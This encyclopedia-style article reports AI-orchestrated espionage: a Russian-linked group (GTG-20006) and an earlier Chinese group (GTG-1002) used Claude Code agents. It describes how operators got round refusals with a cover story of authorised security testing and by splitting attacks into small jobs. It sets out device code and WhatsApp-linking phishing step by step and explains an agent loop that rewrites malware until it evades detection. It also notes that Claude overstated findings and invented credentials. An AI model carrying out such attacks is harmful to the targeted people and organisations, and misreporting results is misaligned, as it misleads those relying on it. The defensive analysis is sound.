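# Russian hackers' use of Claude to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine, 2026

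## Background: the hacking group, Claude Code and AI-run attacks up to November 2025

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that a Russian-linked espionage group had used Claude to automate most stages of its hacking. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for hackers it has observed abusing AI. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, including ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and drone companies. Its members tricked people into giving up access to their email, hijacked hotel Wi-Fi, took over WhatsApp accounts and used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Six weeks earlier Microsoft (2026) had described the hotel attacks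 and traced them to part of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with that link.

### Midnight Blizzard and the SVR

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that others call APT29, Cozy Bear or the Dukes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged the group "almost certainly part of the SVR", Russia's civilian foreign spy agency, in *SVR cyber actors adapt tactics for initial cloud access* (2024). Agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand agreed.

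Microsoft says the group targets governments, diplomats, non-governmental organisations and IT service companies, mainly in the United States and Europe, and that its objectives rarely change. It collects intelligence in support of Russian foreign policy. It targets IT companies partly because access to a supplier can give it access to the supplier's customers. In October 2024 the FBI, NSA, CNMF and NCSC-UK reported in *Update on SVR Cyber Operations and Vulnerability Exploitation* (2024) that SVR hackers had kept up operations against Ukraine since 2021, probably to help the Russian war effort. The agencies also warned that almost any organisation with a badly secured system could become a victim, because the SVR breaks into organisations of no intelligence value and uses their systems to attack its real targets.

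The group's best-known operation dates from 2020, when the SVR's hackers compromised Orion, SolarWinds' software for managing organisations' computer networks, before it reached customers. On 15 April 2021 the US government formally named the SVR as the perpetrator, and its intelligence agencies had high confidence in the finding. According to the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), the SVR could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems. The White House did not say how many of those systems the SVR went on to search.

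Three years later the group broke into Microsoft itself, using a much simpler method. According to Microsoft (2024), the hackers began password spraying in late November 2023, trying a few likely passwords against many accounts until they got into an old test account. That account had permissions it should not have had, which let them read the email of some of Microsoft's senior leaders and cybersecurity and legal staff, and steal messages and attachments. They did not exploit any flaw in Microsoft's products. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024. Its investigation indicated that the hackers were at first looking for what Microsoft knew about the group itself.

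### How an espionage intrusion proceeds

The SolarWinds hack took rare skill, but much of the work in an espionage intrusion is repetitive and requires patience. A hacking group would most want to automate the repetitive work.

An attack begins with reconnaissance, in which the attackers work out which people and organisations are worth attacking and what their systems look like from outside. Traditionally, somebody read public sources, compiled names and addresses, and ran scanning programs to find mail servers and remote log-in pages with known weaknesses. The scanning has been automatic for decades, but somebody still had to interpret the results and choose a way in. The attackers also needed servers to work from. According to the FBI, NSA, CNMF and NCSC-UK, the SVR rented servers from resellers under fake identities, paid in cryptocurrency, and passed its traffic through home broadband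 and mobile networks so that it looked like ordinary customers' traffic.

The next stage is initial access, when the attackers get into the victim's systems. They may guess a password, exploit a software flaw the victim has not fixed, come in through a trusted supplier, or send phishing messages that trick the recipient into letting them in. In 2023 SVR hackers took over the Microsoft accounts of small businesses, used them to pose as technical support in Teams chats, and talked people at government agencies and companies into granting access. This kind of attack needs someone to write the message, keep up the pretence and respond when the victim answers.

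Attackers may lose their initial access when a password is changed, so they put much of their effort into maintaining it. The NCSC saw SVR hackers enrol their own devices in a victim's cloud system, so that the system treated them as legitimate, and use stolen tokens, which keep a user signed in without a password. In one case, a victim had discovered an intrusion and forced every user to reset their password. The hackers logged in to inactive accounts, followed the reset instructions and regained access. On individual computers, attackers may leave an implant, malware that gives them continuing access. Once security products can detect an implant, a programmer has to write a new version, and defenders have long relied on that delay and expense. Attackers also use their initial access to reach other machines and accounts in the same network, which security specialists call lateral movement.

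The purpose of all this is collection and exfiltration, which means finding material and copying it out. The target is often email. Someone has to decide which mailboxes matter, copy them without triggering alerts, and then sort and read what may be years of correspondence in a foreign language.

Until recently, only the most technically sophisticated attackers could carry out the whole sequence, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* by Anthropic staff members Guru, Moix and Klein (2026). Even a well-funded spy service has a limited number of trained people, and their working hours limit how many victims it can work on at once.

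### Claude Code, agents and skills

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for letting Claude write and run software and carry out tasks on a computer. A programmer opens it in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, and tells it in ordinary language what to do. Anthropic designed it for programming, but people can also use it to automate other computer work. Toby Murray, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that many common tasks in an intrusion are similar enough to programming that a coding tool should be able to do them too.

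In such a tool, the model works as an agent. A chatbot stops after producing an answer, but an agent takes a step, such as running a program, uses the result to choose the next step, and continues until the task is done or a person intervenes. *AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025) includes a description of agents that run in loops with only occasional human input and can operate other software, which in an attack might include network scanners and password crackers.

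A skill is a reusable set of written instructions that tells Claude Code how to do a particular job, so the user doesn't have to explain it each time. Legitimate users write skills for chores such as formatting reports. GTG-20006 wrote its operator's expertise into skills for carrying out attacks. Anthropic found that in the phishing operations, the human operator stepped in mainly to refine these skills.

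Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report*, published in August 2025, describes an earlier and simpler criminal use of the same idea. An extortionist used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000. The extortionist kept a standing instruction file that Claude Code consulted throughout. The file listed preferred methods of attack and gave a cover story that the user was an authorised security tester. Within those preferences, the model still made tactical decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take.

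Using a commercial model also exposes attackers in a new way, because the company that provides it can see some of their work. Claude Code acts on the user's computer, but the model behind it runs on servers outside the user's control, so instructions and results have to pass between the two. A victim sees at most the part of an attack that reaches its own network, such as an odd log-in or a suspicious file. Anthropic can see a target list before anyone on it has received a message, malware while the attacker is still writing it, and several victims of the same operator. It does not see work that the hackers do by hand or with another company's model.

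Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Four in five had misused Claude Code. Most used the model for preparation, and 69 percent sought help building tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network, which suggests that using Claude for a whole attack, from the first scan to the final theft, was uncommon during this period. The researchers rated 33 percent of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56 percent in the second, though they say better detection may explain some of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, so the figures do not describe all misuse.

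### GTG-1002, the Chinese precedent

The clearest example before the Russian case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic called the group behind it GTG-1002 and judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The roughly 30 targets were technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and made the campaign public in November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

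The hackers had built a framework around Claude Code that broke each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to separate instances of the model. Each job looked legitimate on its own. To get past Claude's training to refuse harmful work, the operators claimed to be employees of cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. They then picked a target and let the model search for weaknesses, test them, collect passwords, explore the network and sort what it found by intelligence value.

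Human operators still made the riskiest decisions. They approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimated that they intervened perhaps four to six times per campaign. In one example from the full report, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator worked for five to twenty minutes.

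Anthropic concluded that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, which at the peak arrived several times a second, too fast for anyone to have typed them. But Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the hackers' use of Claude. The estimate would leave out any time they spent building the framework elsewhere or checking results by hand, and so would overstate AI's share.

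The operators must have done some checking by hand, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic called the need to verify all of Claude's claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of intrusions among the about 30 targets and gave no exact number. Guru and colleagues later wrote that the victims included government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

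Many security specialists were unimpressed. Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces, such as a domain or a file name, that defenders can search for in their own records. Without these, Murray wrote, organisations could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them. Outside researchers also could not match the activity to a known group. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the researchers Daniel Card, who called the affair "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, who doubted that the hackers had got more out of the models than everyone else could. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had told a US senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules bent in their own favour.

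Murray thought it unsurprising that Claude Code could do such work, which makes Anthropic's account more believable, but he was wary of the suggestion that it had done the work so reliably. There was less disagreement about the human contribution than the headlines implied. Anthropic itself told CyberScoop that effective attacks of this kind still needed skilled people (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). The complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, has since given the campaign an entry, but the entry is based on Anthropic's account and so adds no independent confirmation.

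Later events have supported the report's forecast more than the doubts about capability. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It had also changed its practice on evidence. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the new report included indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had published its own findings on the Russian case.

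### The scope of the September 2026 report

GTG-20006 is one of many cases in that report, which covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas of harm: hacking, surveillance, covert propaganda and other influence campaigns, fraud, work on conventional weapons, misuse of biology, and distillation (here, training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, and warned that they are not typical. It published no overall figures for misuse, as Martin also noted, so the report cannot show how common operations like the Russian one are.

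In all the cyber cases, including the Russian group's campaign, the attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable models, Fable and Mythos, and the report's only case of misuse involving models of that class was distillation. The company says safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

The cases in Anthropic's report span December 2025 to August 2026, but the company gives individual dates for few of GTG-20006's operations. The earliest firm date for the campaign comes from Microsoft, which has observed Storm-2945, its name for the part of Midnight Blizzard behind the hotel attacks, conducting phishing and other operations with the help of AI since February 2026.

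## From February 2026: automated phishing and the takeover of email and WhatsApp accounts

The attacks that Microsoft dates to February 2026 used device code phishing, a technique Midnight Blizzard had already used for about eighteen months. The attacker persuades someone to enter a code on a genuine sign-in page, which logs the attacker in to that person's account. Microsoft observed Storm-2945 doing this to selected targets, registering its own devices in their organisations and then collecting data from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online email and office service. Microsoft calls these operations "AI-augmented" but does not say what the AI contributed. Anthropic describes what Claude did in the group's phishing but does not date it, so the published evidence does not show how much of the automation existed in February and how much the hackers added later.

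### Device code phishing before 2026

Microsoft (2025) first reported the trick as the work of a group it called Storm-2372, active since August 2024. The targets included governments, non-governmental organisations, universities and companies in defence, telecommunications and energy, in Europe, North America, Africa and the Middle East. The hackers probably made first contact on WhatsApp, Signal or Microsoft Teams, posing as a prominent person of interest to the target. After building some rapport, they emailed an invitation to an online meeting, with a code that looked like a meeting ID. Once in an account, they searched its mail for words such as "password", "secret" and "ministry", copied the messages they found, and sent colleagues the same kind of invitation from the victim's address.

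At first Microsoft had only moderate confidence that Storm-2372 served Russian interests. On 31 July 2026, the day it published its findings on the hotel attacks, it added that it now considered Storm-2372 a part of Midnight Blizzard that specialised in getting into accounts. Google researchers Roncone and Shields (2025) reported in *Creative Phishing Attack on Prominent Academics and Critics of Russia* that a group they call UNC6293 used the same method in late June 2025, trying to get people to link an attacker's device to their Microsoft 365 accounts through device codes. Google connects UNC6293 with Midnight Blizzard.

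Hackers were already sending false invitations, stealing tokens and searching stolen mail before 2026. In 2026, they began using AI for much of the surrounding work.

### How the trick works

Device codes let people sign in on equipment such as smart TVs and printers, where typing a password is awkward or impossible. The TV shows a short code, the owner enters it in a browser on a phone or laptop and signs in there, and the TV gains access to the account. The sign-in service cannot verify that the device requesting access belongs to the person approving it. The attack exploits this by using the hackers' computer in place of the TV.

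1. The hackers start a device sign-in with Microsoft and receive a code. They pass it to the victim in an invitation or on a web page, perhaps as a meeting ID or as something needed to open a document.
2. The victim goes to Microsoft's own page for entering device codes. The address is correct and the page is real, so the usual advice to look out for a misspelt domain does not help.
3. The victim enters the code. Microsoft asks anyone who is not already signed in for a password and a second factor, such as a number from a phone app. The second factor does not stop the attack, because the right person is giving it to the right company. A victim who is already signed in only has to confirm.
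4. Microsoft issues tokens to the device that asked for the code, which is the hackers' computer. An access token opens the victim's email and files for a short time, and a refresh token obtains new access tokens when the old ones expire. The hackers never learn the password and do not need it.
5. The hackers use the refresh token to register a device of their own in the organisation's Entra ID, the Microsoft system that manages its accounts and devices. With that device they can obtain a Primary Refresh Token, which opens more of the organisation's services and gives them longer-lasting access. Microsoft first saw Storm-2372 working towards this in February 2025.

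In May 2026, Storm-2945, which Google tracks as UNC7005, used a fake conference invitation to present the code. *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* (Paganini, 2026), drawing on Google's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (2026), describes a web page the hackers built to imitate an invitation to GLOBSEC, a real security forum. The page asked for detailed registration information, including a choice of wine for a nonexistent dinner, and then displayed a Microsoft device code for the visitor to enter. Some of the group's pages also checked each visitor's system for signs of automated analysis before showing the phishing content, according to *Google flags Russian spies abusing real login features* (Lagonsin, 2026).

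The GLOBSEC form still contained a reference to "Embassy security policy", left over from an earlier version aimed at someone else. When Google flagged the page, the hackers rewrote it within days and blamed "technical difficulties".

Microsoft also saw the group use a variant called OAuth code phishing. OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one program or website access to their account with another. The victim signs in to a genuine service, which produces a web address containing a code. The attackers then ask for the address or the code, as if sending it were part of joining the event. The Hacker News' *Suspected Russian Hackers Abuse Google OAuth and WhatsApp Linking to Hijack Accounts* (2026) reports that UNC6293 was doing this as recently as June 2026.

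### What Claude did in the phishing operations

GTG-20006 built AI workflows for separate phishing tasks. According to Anthropic, the hackers used AI to examine email and remote log-in systems from the outside and to compile target lists from public information. One workflow researched domain names, registered them and set up the servers to send the phishing emails. Others sent the emails and checked for signs that an attack had succeeded.

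Most of this work is easy, but the hackers have to keep repeating it. When defenders find and block a phishing domain, the hackers need a new one with a plausible name and a working server. The Hacker News reports that UNC5976, a separate group that Google also suspects of being Russian, created at least twelve new domains after March 2026, and that Google disrupted all of them. Replacing domains and servers at that rate leaves hackers less time to choose targets and read what they steal.

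Each device code expires after 15 minutes, so if the hackers email a code and the target opens the message later than that, the attack fails. Storm-2372 may have built rapport partly for this reason, since someone expecting a meeting is more likely to open the invitation promptly. Alternatively, hackers can use software that requests a new code when the victim arrives at the phishing page, checks repeatedly whether the victim has signed in, and saves the tokens as soon as Microsoft issues them.

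GTG-20006 had its own framework for managing device code phishing, called Embassy Kit. Anthropic does not explain how it worked, so it is unclear whether the kit generated codes in this way. It was part of a larger platform for spying on cloud email, which the group kept developing and used to steal Microsoft 365 tokens from diplomats and government staff. The hackers also had a phishing platform that imitated government bodies and other organisations of interest, and a console for managing the accounts they had taken over. The name Embassy Kit recalls the leftover embassy text on the GLOBSEC page, but on its own this is weak evidence that the two companies saw the same operation, because embassies are such obvious bait for diplomats.

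After a successful log-in, the hackers' priority was to keep access and extract the mail. They automated the registration of their own devices in victims' organisations, the last of the five steps above. Anthropic mentions no separate workflow for renewing stolen tokens. Ordinary software can do this with refresh tokens, without help from an AI model.

The hackers exported some mailboxes in bulk and used AI to extract and organise the stolen material. Storm-2372, by contrast, searched for a few revealing words and copied the matches. A keyword search limits how much a spy has to read, but it misses any message without those words. If a model can sort whole mailboxes, the hackers can take everything and decide later what matters. Anthropic says the platform yielded mail records from at least eight organisations, though it does not say how well Claude sorted them.

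Anthropic says the human operators' main part in this work was revising skills, but it gives no examples of the revisions. Its account covers only phishing by email, whereas Google thinks the hackers probably made first contact through encrypted messaging apps. Posing as a well-known person in a chat may take days of plausible replies, and neither company says whether a human or a model wrote them. Anthropic's finding about the human role may therefore not apply to the chats.

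Attackers other than the SVR were also automating device code phishing in 2026. In April, Microsoft described a criminal campaign, associated with a phishing kit for hire called EvilTokens, that used AI to write emails suited to each victim's job and ran on thousands of short-lived servers. It generated codes when victims clicked, and Microsoft found that it succeeded more often than traditional device code attacks. In some cases the criminals registered a new device within ten minutes of the break-in. IMDA, Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, issued a warning to the companies it oversees, *AI-Enabled Device Code Phishing Campaign* (2026), on the day of Microsoft's post. UNC5976 collected tokens automatically with scripts on Google's cloud service, so automated token theft did not always depend on a model like Claude.

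AI probably made more difference to the range of operations one team could attempt. Google judged UNC7005 less technically sophisticated than UNC6293 and worse at hiding its activity, yet UNC7005 used more methods, sometimes several in the same month. UNC6293 typically targeted fewer than five people at a time, but in late May 2026 UNC7005 ran a much broader campaign against academics, diplomats and Russia specialists, mostly in the United States. It offered them a fake "Summit Companion App" that installed commercially available password-stealing malware on Windows and Mac computers. Lagonsin reports that Google thought rented malware and language models had shortened the time UNC7005 needed to prepare new operations. Google's remark concerns malware, but it is consistent with what Anthropic saw in the phishing.

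### WhatsApp accounts

WhatsApp lets people use one account on several devices, such as a phone and a laptop. The user approves each extra device by scanning a QR code or entering a linking code. An attacker who tricks the user into approving their device can then read messages, see the contact list and send messages in the user's name, as MITRE's *Linked Devices* explains. End-to-end encryption prevents outsiders from reading messages in transit, but it does not stop this attack because WhatsApp treats the attacker's device as one of the user's own.

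Anthropic found that GTG-20006 had built a platform of headless browsers, which are web browsers controlled by software and run without a window. Each could act as a linked device on a victim's account. The hackers used them to bulk-export conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Their targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

Anthropic does not say how the hackers persuaded these people to approve the link, but Google's findings on UNC7005 suggest the most likely method. In May and June 2026, UNC7005 created pages that imitated WhatsApp and invited people to a supposedly secure call, chat or document exchange. According to CyberInsider, the page asked for the victim's phone number, which the hackers used to start a real linking request. The page then showed the genuine QR code or linking code that WhatsApp had produced, and victims who followed the instructions approved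 the hackers' device. This is the same device code phishing technique used against Microsoft accounts.

After the link was complete, the page could also record the victim. If the victim chose a voice call, the page asked for access to the camera and microphone, played a fake ringing sequence, and sent the hackers a recording of the victim waiting for an answer.

Victims had little reason to notice the linked device, because linking one does not lock the owner out and their phones kept working. Dutch intelligence agencies made the same point about a Russian-linked campaign against Signal and WhatsApp users, according to eWeek's *Russian-Linked Phishing Campaign Targets Signal, WhatsApp Users*. The hackers also turned off read receipts, which tell a sender when the recipient has opened a message. Otherwise a friend might have asked why a message showed as read when the victim had never seen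 it. The extra device still appeared in the account's list of linked devices, but people seldom check that list without a reason.

Russian hackers had linked devices in this way before. In November 2024 a different group, Star Blizzard, sent people a QR code that supposedly let them join a WhatsApp group about Ukrainian NGOs. Microsoft found that the code linked their accounts to the attackers, who could then export the messages with existing tools. Google has described another Russia-linked group that targeted Ukrainian soldiers' Signal accounts with pages imitating an app the army uses to guide artillery. GTG-20006 added a system for operating the linked accounts through automated browsers, which suits a group that wants to collect from several people at once.

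### Camera streams

The group also gained access to live video from other people's cameras. Anthropic says the hackers found flaws in how some camera-streaming services checked permissions, and used them to list the services' users and collect tokens that opened those users' streams. This method did not require the victims to make any mistake. Anthropic does not name the services or say what the cameras showed.

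### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence against device code phishing is to turn off device code sign-in. Microsoft recommends that organisations use the access rules in Entra ID to block it wherever possible and allow it only where they need it. This disrupts very little for most organisations without equipment that depends on it, but those with meeting-room screens, printers or other devices that sign in this way have to find them and then either replace them or write exceptions.

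Blocking device codes does not stop the group's other methods. UNC7005 already used several, and a hacker can switch to asking for an OAuth code or sending a WhatsApp link. Stronger second factors are also limited. The passkeys Microsoft recommends defeat many kinds of phishing because they will not work on a fake sign-in page, but the page in this attack is real. The user can still catch the deception at the confirmation screen, where Microsoft names the application that is about to gain access. It helps to teach staff to read that screen and to be suspicious of any code someone else sends them.

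Organisations can also make a stolen log-in less useful. Microsoft suggests limiting which users can register new devices, which would make it harder for attackers to prolong their access, though staff would then need the IT department's help more often. It also recommends rules that block risky-looking sign-ins or require further proof of identity. These rules are less reliable against Storm-2372, which routed its traffic through the victims' own regions to make its log-ins look normal.

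Changing the password is not enough to secure an account that has been taken over. Administrators also need to revoke the refresh tokens, and even then Microsoft found that access tokens already issued could keep working for up to an hour, long enough to copy a lot of mail. Microsoft therefore advises temporarily disabling the account, which briefly interrupts the person's work. Investigators should also look for devices registered around the time of the suspicious log-in.

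These measures protect accounts that an employer manages, but the groups Google studied often targeted personal ones. Hackers can use a captured personal account to approach an official's colleagues. A ministry cannot set access rules for an official's private email or see who has linked a browser to their WhatsApp, so the official has to check these accounts. Paganini relays Google's advice to check WhatsApp's list of linked devices and to distrust any request for account access that follows an unsolicited message. Google also tells people never to create an app password at someone's request. App passwords let a program into a Google account without the second factor, and both UNC6293 and UNC7005 have tried to obtain them. People at high risk can join Google's Advanced Protection Program, which blocks app passwords, but they then cannot use programs that need one to sign in.

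## How AI rebuilt the malware after detection, and how much of the operation ran by itself

GTG-20006 didn't need malware to get into accounts through their sign-in pages, but used it to reach information stored elsewhere, such as files on a computer, passwords saved in a browser and data on a phone. Security products tend to detect malware eventually, so the group built a system in which AI agents noticed when its malware was detected, altered it and put it back into use. Anthropic bases its claim that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders" on this system.

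### The toolkit

Anthropic describes a toolkit with two families of Windows implants, a kit for breaking into phones, a program that stole passwords saved in web browsers, and the phishing platform and account console used in the group's email attacks. AI workflows helped the hackers maintain all of these. The password stealer arrived disguised as a software update, along with programs that gave the hackers full remote control of the computer. The hackers designed these programs to block the computer's security updates, so that it would never receive detection signatures published later.

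Anthropic also lists seven names: PowerChrome, WUEngine, Shadow C2, MiniPlasma and CloudSyncSvc for Windows, GiftDrop for Android, and DarkSword for iPhones. It mostly does not say what each one does. PowerChrome is presumably the password stealer or a part of it, since Chrome is a browser. CloudSyncSvc may be CornFlake, the main implant in the hotel attacks, because Microsoft found CornFlake labeled "Cloud Sync Service".

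At least three of the seven had a history outside this campaign. The best known is DarkSword, an exploit chain (a series of software flaws that an attacker uses one after another to take control of a device). According to Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), it combined six flaws to take over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7 when their owners opened a malicious web page. Google found several spyware vendors and suspected state groups using it from November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. A suspected Russian group, UNC6353, planted it on hacked Ukrainian websites and used it to collect messages, contacts, location history and stored passwords.

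Google published its findings on 18 March 2026, and within about a week a version of DarkSword had appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future told CyberScoop that iPhone exploits had been so expensive that mostly only states had them, and worried that the leak would change this, which it soon did. The Hacker News (2026) reported that on 26 March TA446, another Russian group, sent emails that led to DarkSword, and that the recipients included the opposition politician Leonid Volkov. Proofpoint, which analysed the emails, had never seen TA446 target Apple devices before. Anthropic does not say when or how GTG-20006 got its copy.

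MiniPlasma exploits a Windows flaw to give a program already running on a computer the highest level of access. By 19 May 2026 anyone could download its source code and a ready-to-run version, and it worked even on fully updated machines, according to ThaiCERT's *New “MiniPlasma” Windows Zero-Day Vulnerability Could Allow SYSTEM Privilege Escalation* (2026). Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw in December 2020, but the fix had problems, according to Sophos (2026), and Microsoft released another in June 2026. By then Sophos, which sells security software, had a signature for MiniPlasma. The public release is one of the few clues to when GTG-20006 did its work, because the group probably did not have this tool before May.

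GiftDrop is a rebranded version of GiftsExpress, a surveillance program for Android. The group's WhatsApp platform also relied partly on borrowed code from WPPConnect, an open-source library that automates WhatsApp.

Other hackers could therefore have assembled much of this toolkit. Anthropic concluded from its study of 832 banned accounts that high-risk users now differed from low-risk ones in how well they could organise AI and other tools into a working system, rather than in technical skill. GTG-20006 fits that finding, since its most unusual piece of engineering was the system that kept its tools in use.

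### The rebuilding loop

A signature is a pattern by which a security product recognises a known piece of malware. The simplest kind is a fingerprint of the whole file, which changes if anything in the file changes. A better signature picks out a distinctive stretch of code that survives small edits, and the attacker then has to find that stretch and rewrite it. Malware writers were testing their programs against antivirus products and revising them long before language models existed. GTG-20006 gave the whole job to agents, which worked in a loop:

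1. Agents check whether any security product detects the malware that the group is using.
2. When a product flags a tool, the agents identify the part that gave it away, change that part and build a new version.
3. The agents test the new version. If a product still detects it, they change it again, and they keep going until nothing does.
4. The finished version goes onto disposable web servers, ready for use. Victims' devices download it from there after a phishing message, a hijacked hotel connection or a ClickFix page (a fake error or update page that persuades people to run malware by hand) has sent them to it.

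Rebuilding malware after detection suits an AI agent because the agent can test the result without relying on the model's own claims. If a security product flags the new file, the agent can try again without asking anyone. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, Claude reported credentials that did not work, and people had to check its claims. However, a new version of the malware might escape detection because the changes have broken it, so the hackers would also need to check that it still worked. Anthropic does not say whether the agents did this.

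It also gives no figures for how long a rebuild took, how many versions the agents produced or how often they failed, and it doesn't name the security products they tested against. It mostly describes what the group designed the agents to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of results.

Microsoft's findings give the description some support. Microsoft saw the hackers "rapidly iterating" on CornFlake. In ChocoShell, a password stealer from the same attacks, it found comments that named specific Microsoft signatures and explained how the code avoided them. The style of the comments suggested to Microsoft that AI might have helped write the program. A model revising code to evade particular detections could well leave such comments, but so could a careful human programmer. The two companies cooperated on the investigation, so their findings are not fully independent, but Microsoft examined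 the malware itself, while Anthropic looked at how the hackers used Claude.

Microsoft found that FruitStone, the hackers' control panel for the hotel attacks, could also send a new version of the CornFlake malware to a computer it already controlled. A rebuilt version could therefore help the hackers in new attacks and also preserve their existing access, if it arrived before the victim's security product caught the old version.

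### Has AI shifted the cost to defenders?

Anthropic argues that AI agents spare attackers most of the delay and expense that detection used to cause them. Defenders still have to find a sample, analyse it, write a signature that does not flag harmless programs, and deliver it to every customer.

If each version of a tool goes undetected for a time D, and the hackers then need a time R to rebuild it, they can use the tool for D / (D + R) of the time. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones for this group.

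| Time undetected | Time to rebuild | Share of time the tool is usable | New versions in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 10 days | 67% | 1 |
| 20 days | 6 hours | 99% | 1.5 |
| 6 hours | 10 days | 2% | 3 |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 50% | 60 |

If defenders take 20 days to detect each version of the malware, cutting the rebuild from ten days to six hours raises the share of time the hackers have a working tool from 67 to 99 percent. AI makes far more difference when defenders are quick. If they detect every version within six hours, hackers who need ten days to rebuild almost never have a working tool. Hackers who rebuild in six hours have a working tool half the time, and the defenders have to deal with 60 versions a month instead of three.

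The calculation leaves out several things, some of which weaken Anthropic's case. It assumes that the hackers have only one version ready at a time. A well-funded spy service can keep spares, in which case it lost little time to detection even before AI, and the agents mainly save it programmers' wages. The calculation also treats detection as only an interruption. A defender who finds an implant can remove it, and a new version does not restore the hackers' access to the cleaned machine. The defender can also look up the server the implant was contacting and search for other computers that contacted it.

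Other omitted factors help the hackers. New signatures take time to reach every computer, and GTG-20006's malware tried to stop them from reaching infected ones.

Anthropic's claim is narrower than its phrase about inverted costs suggests. It says that capable attackers can "at least in theory" get past traditional detections faster than defenders can produce them, and that the threat is to "static detections alone", which recognise a program by what its file contains. Martin kept the first qualification when he quoted the claim. The evidence shows that a state-linked group built a loop to rebuild its malware after detection. Whether the loop worked faster than defenders in practice depends on how long the group took to get past each detection and how long defenders took to produce a new one, and neither company has published those times.

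### Defences that survive a rebuild

A rebuilt implant is a new file that does the same job. It still has to start whenever the computer does, find saved passwords and send them somewhere. Changing the file alone does not defeat security products that watch for these actions instead of looking for a particular file.

Microsoft's advice on the hotel attacks relies heavily on this kind of detection. Its alerts trigger when a program interferes with antivirus scanning, installs itself as a suspicious new service or extracts passwords from a browser. Microsoft also published a search for programs and compressed files appearing on a computer within two minutes of the computer checking a Wi-Fi connection. The search would find a previously unseen version of the malware, but Microsoft warns that it would also find harmless downloads, so somebody has to go through the results. The single file fingerprint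 that Microsoft published for CornFlake, from a copy it first saw on 3 July, would not match a later build.

Agents could use the same trial and error to change how the malware behaves. ChocoShell already contained code to avoid one of Microsoft's behavioural detections, so the hackers were not concerned only with signatures. But behaviour is harder to change than a file's appearance, because a password stealer still has to read passwords. The hackers have to find a less conspicuous way to do so, and there are fewer of those than ways to rewrite a file.

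Fixing the underlying flaw is more reliable where possible. According to Google, Apple had fixed all six flaws DarkSword exploits by iOS 26.3, and most of them earlier. However often agents rebuild the program, it will not break into an updated iPhone unless somebody finds new flaws. The same should be true of MiniPlasma on Windows computers with the June 2026 fix, though some caution is warranted because the 2020 fix failed.

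The rebuilding loop also played no part in the campaign's main way in, device code phishing, which puts no file on the victim's computer for a signature to match. Vectra AI's *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* recommends watching how accounts behave, because an agent inside a network still has to log in and reach services as some user. Warning signs might include an account signing in from an unexpected place or opening systems its owner has never used. Vectra has an interest in recommending this kind of detection because it sells it, but the reasoning is sound for stolen accounts, except where hackers disguise their location.

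### How much ran without people

People chose the campaign's targets and directed Claude as it carried out parts of the break-ins. Some of the upkeep ran without human involvement.

Anthropic puts GTG-20006 in the middle of the range of automation it observed. Some other attackers in its report used Claude only as a programming assistant. Criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, were at the opposite extreme. In one of their operations, agents did nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of log-in tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. GTG-20006 had Claude run commands on victims' systems, collect credentials and move from one machine to another, but a person made each targeting decision.

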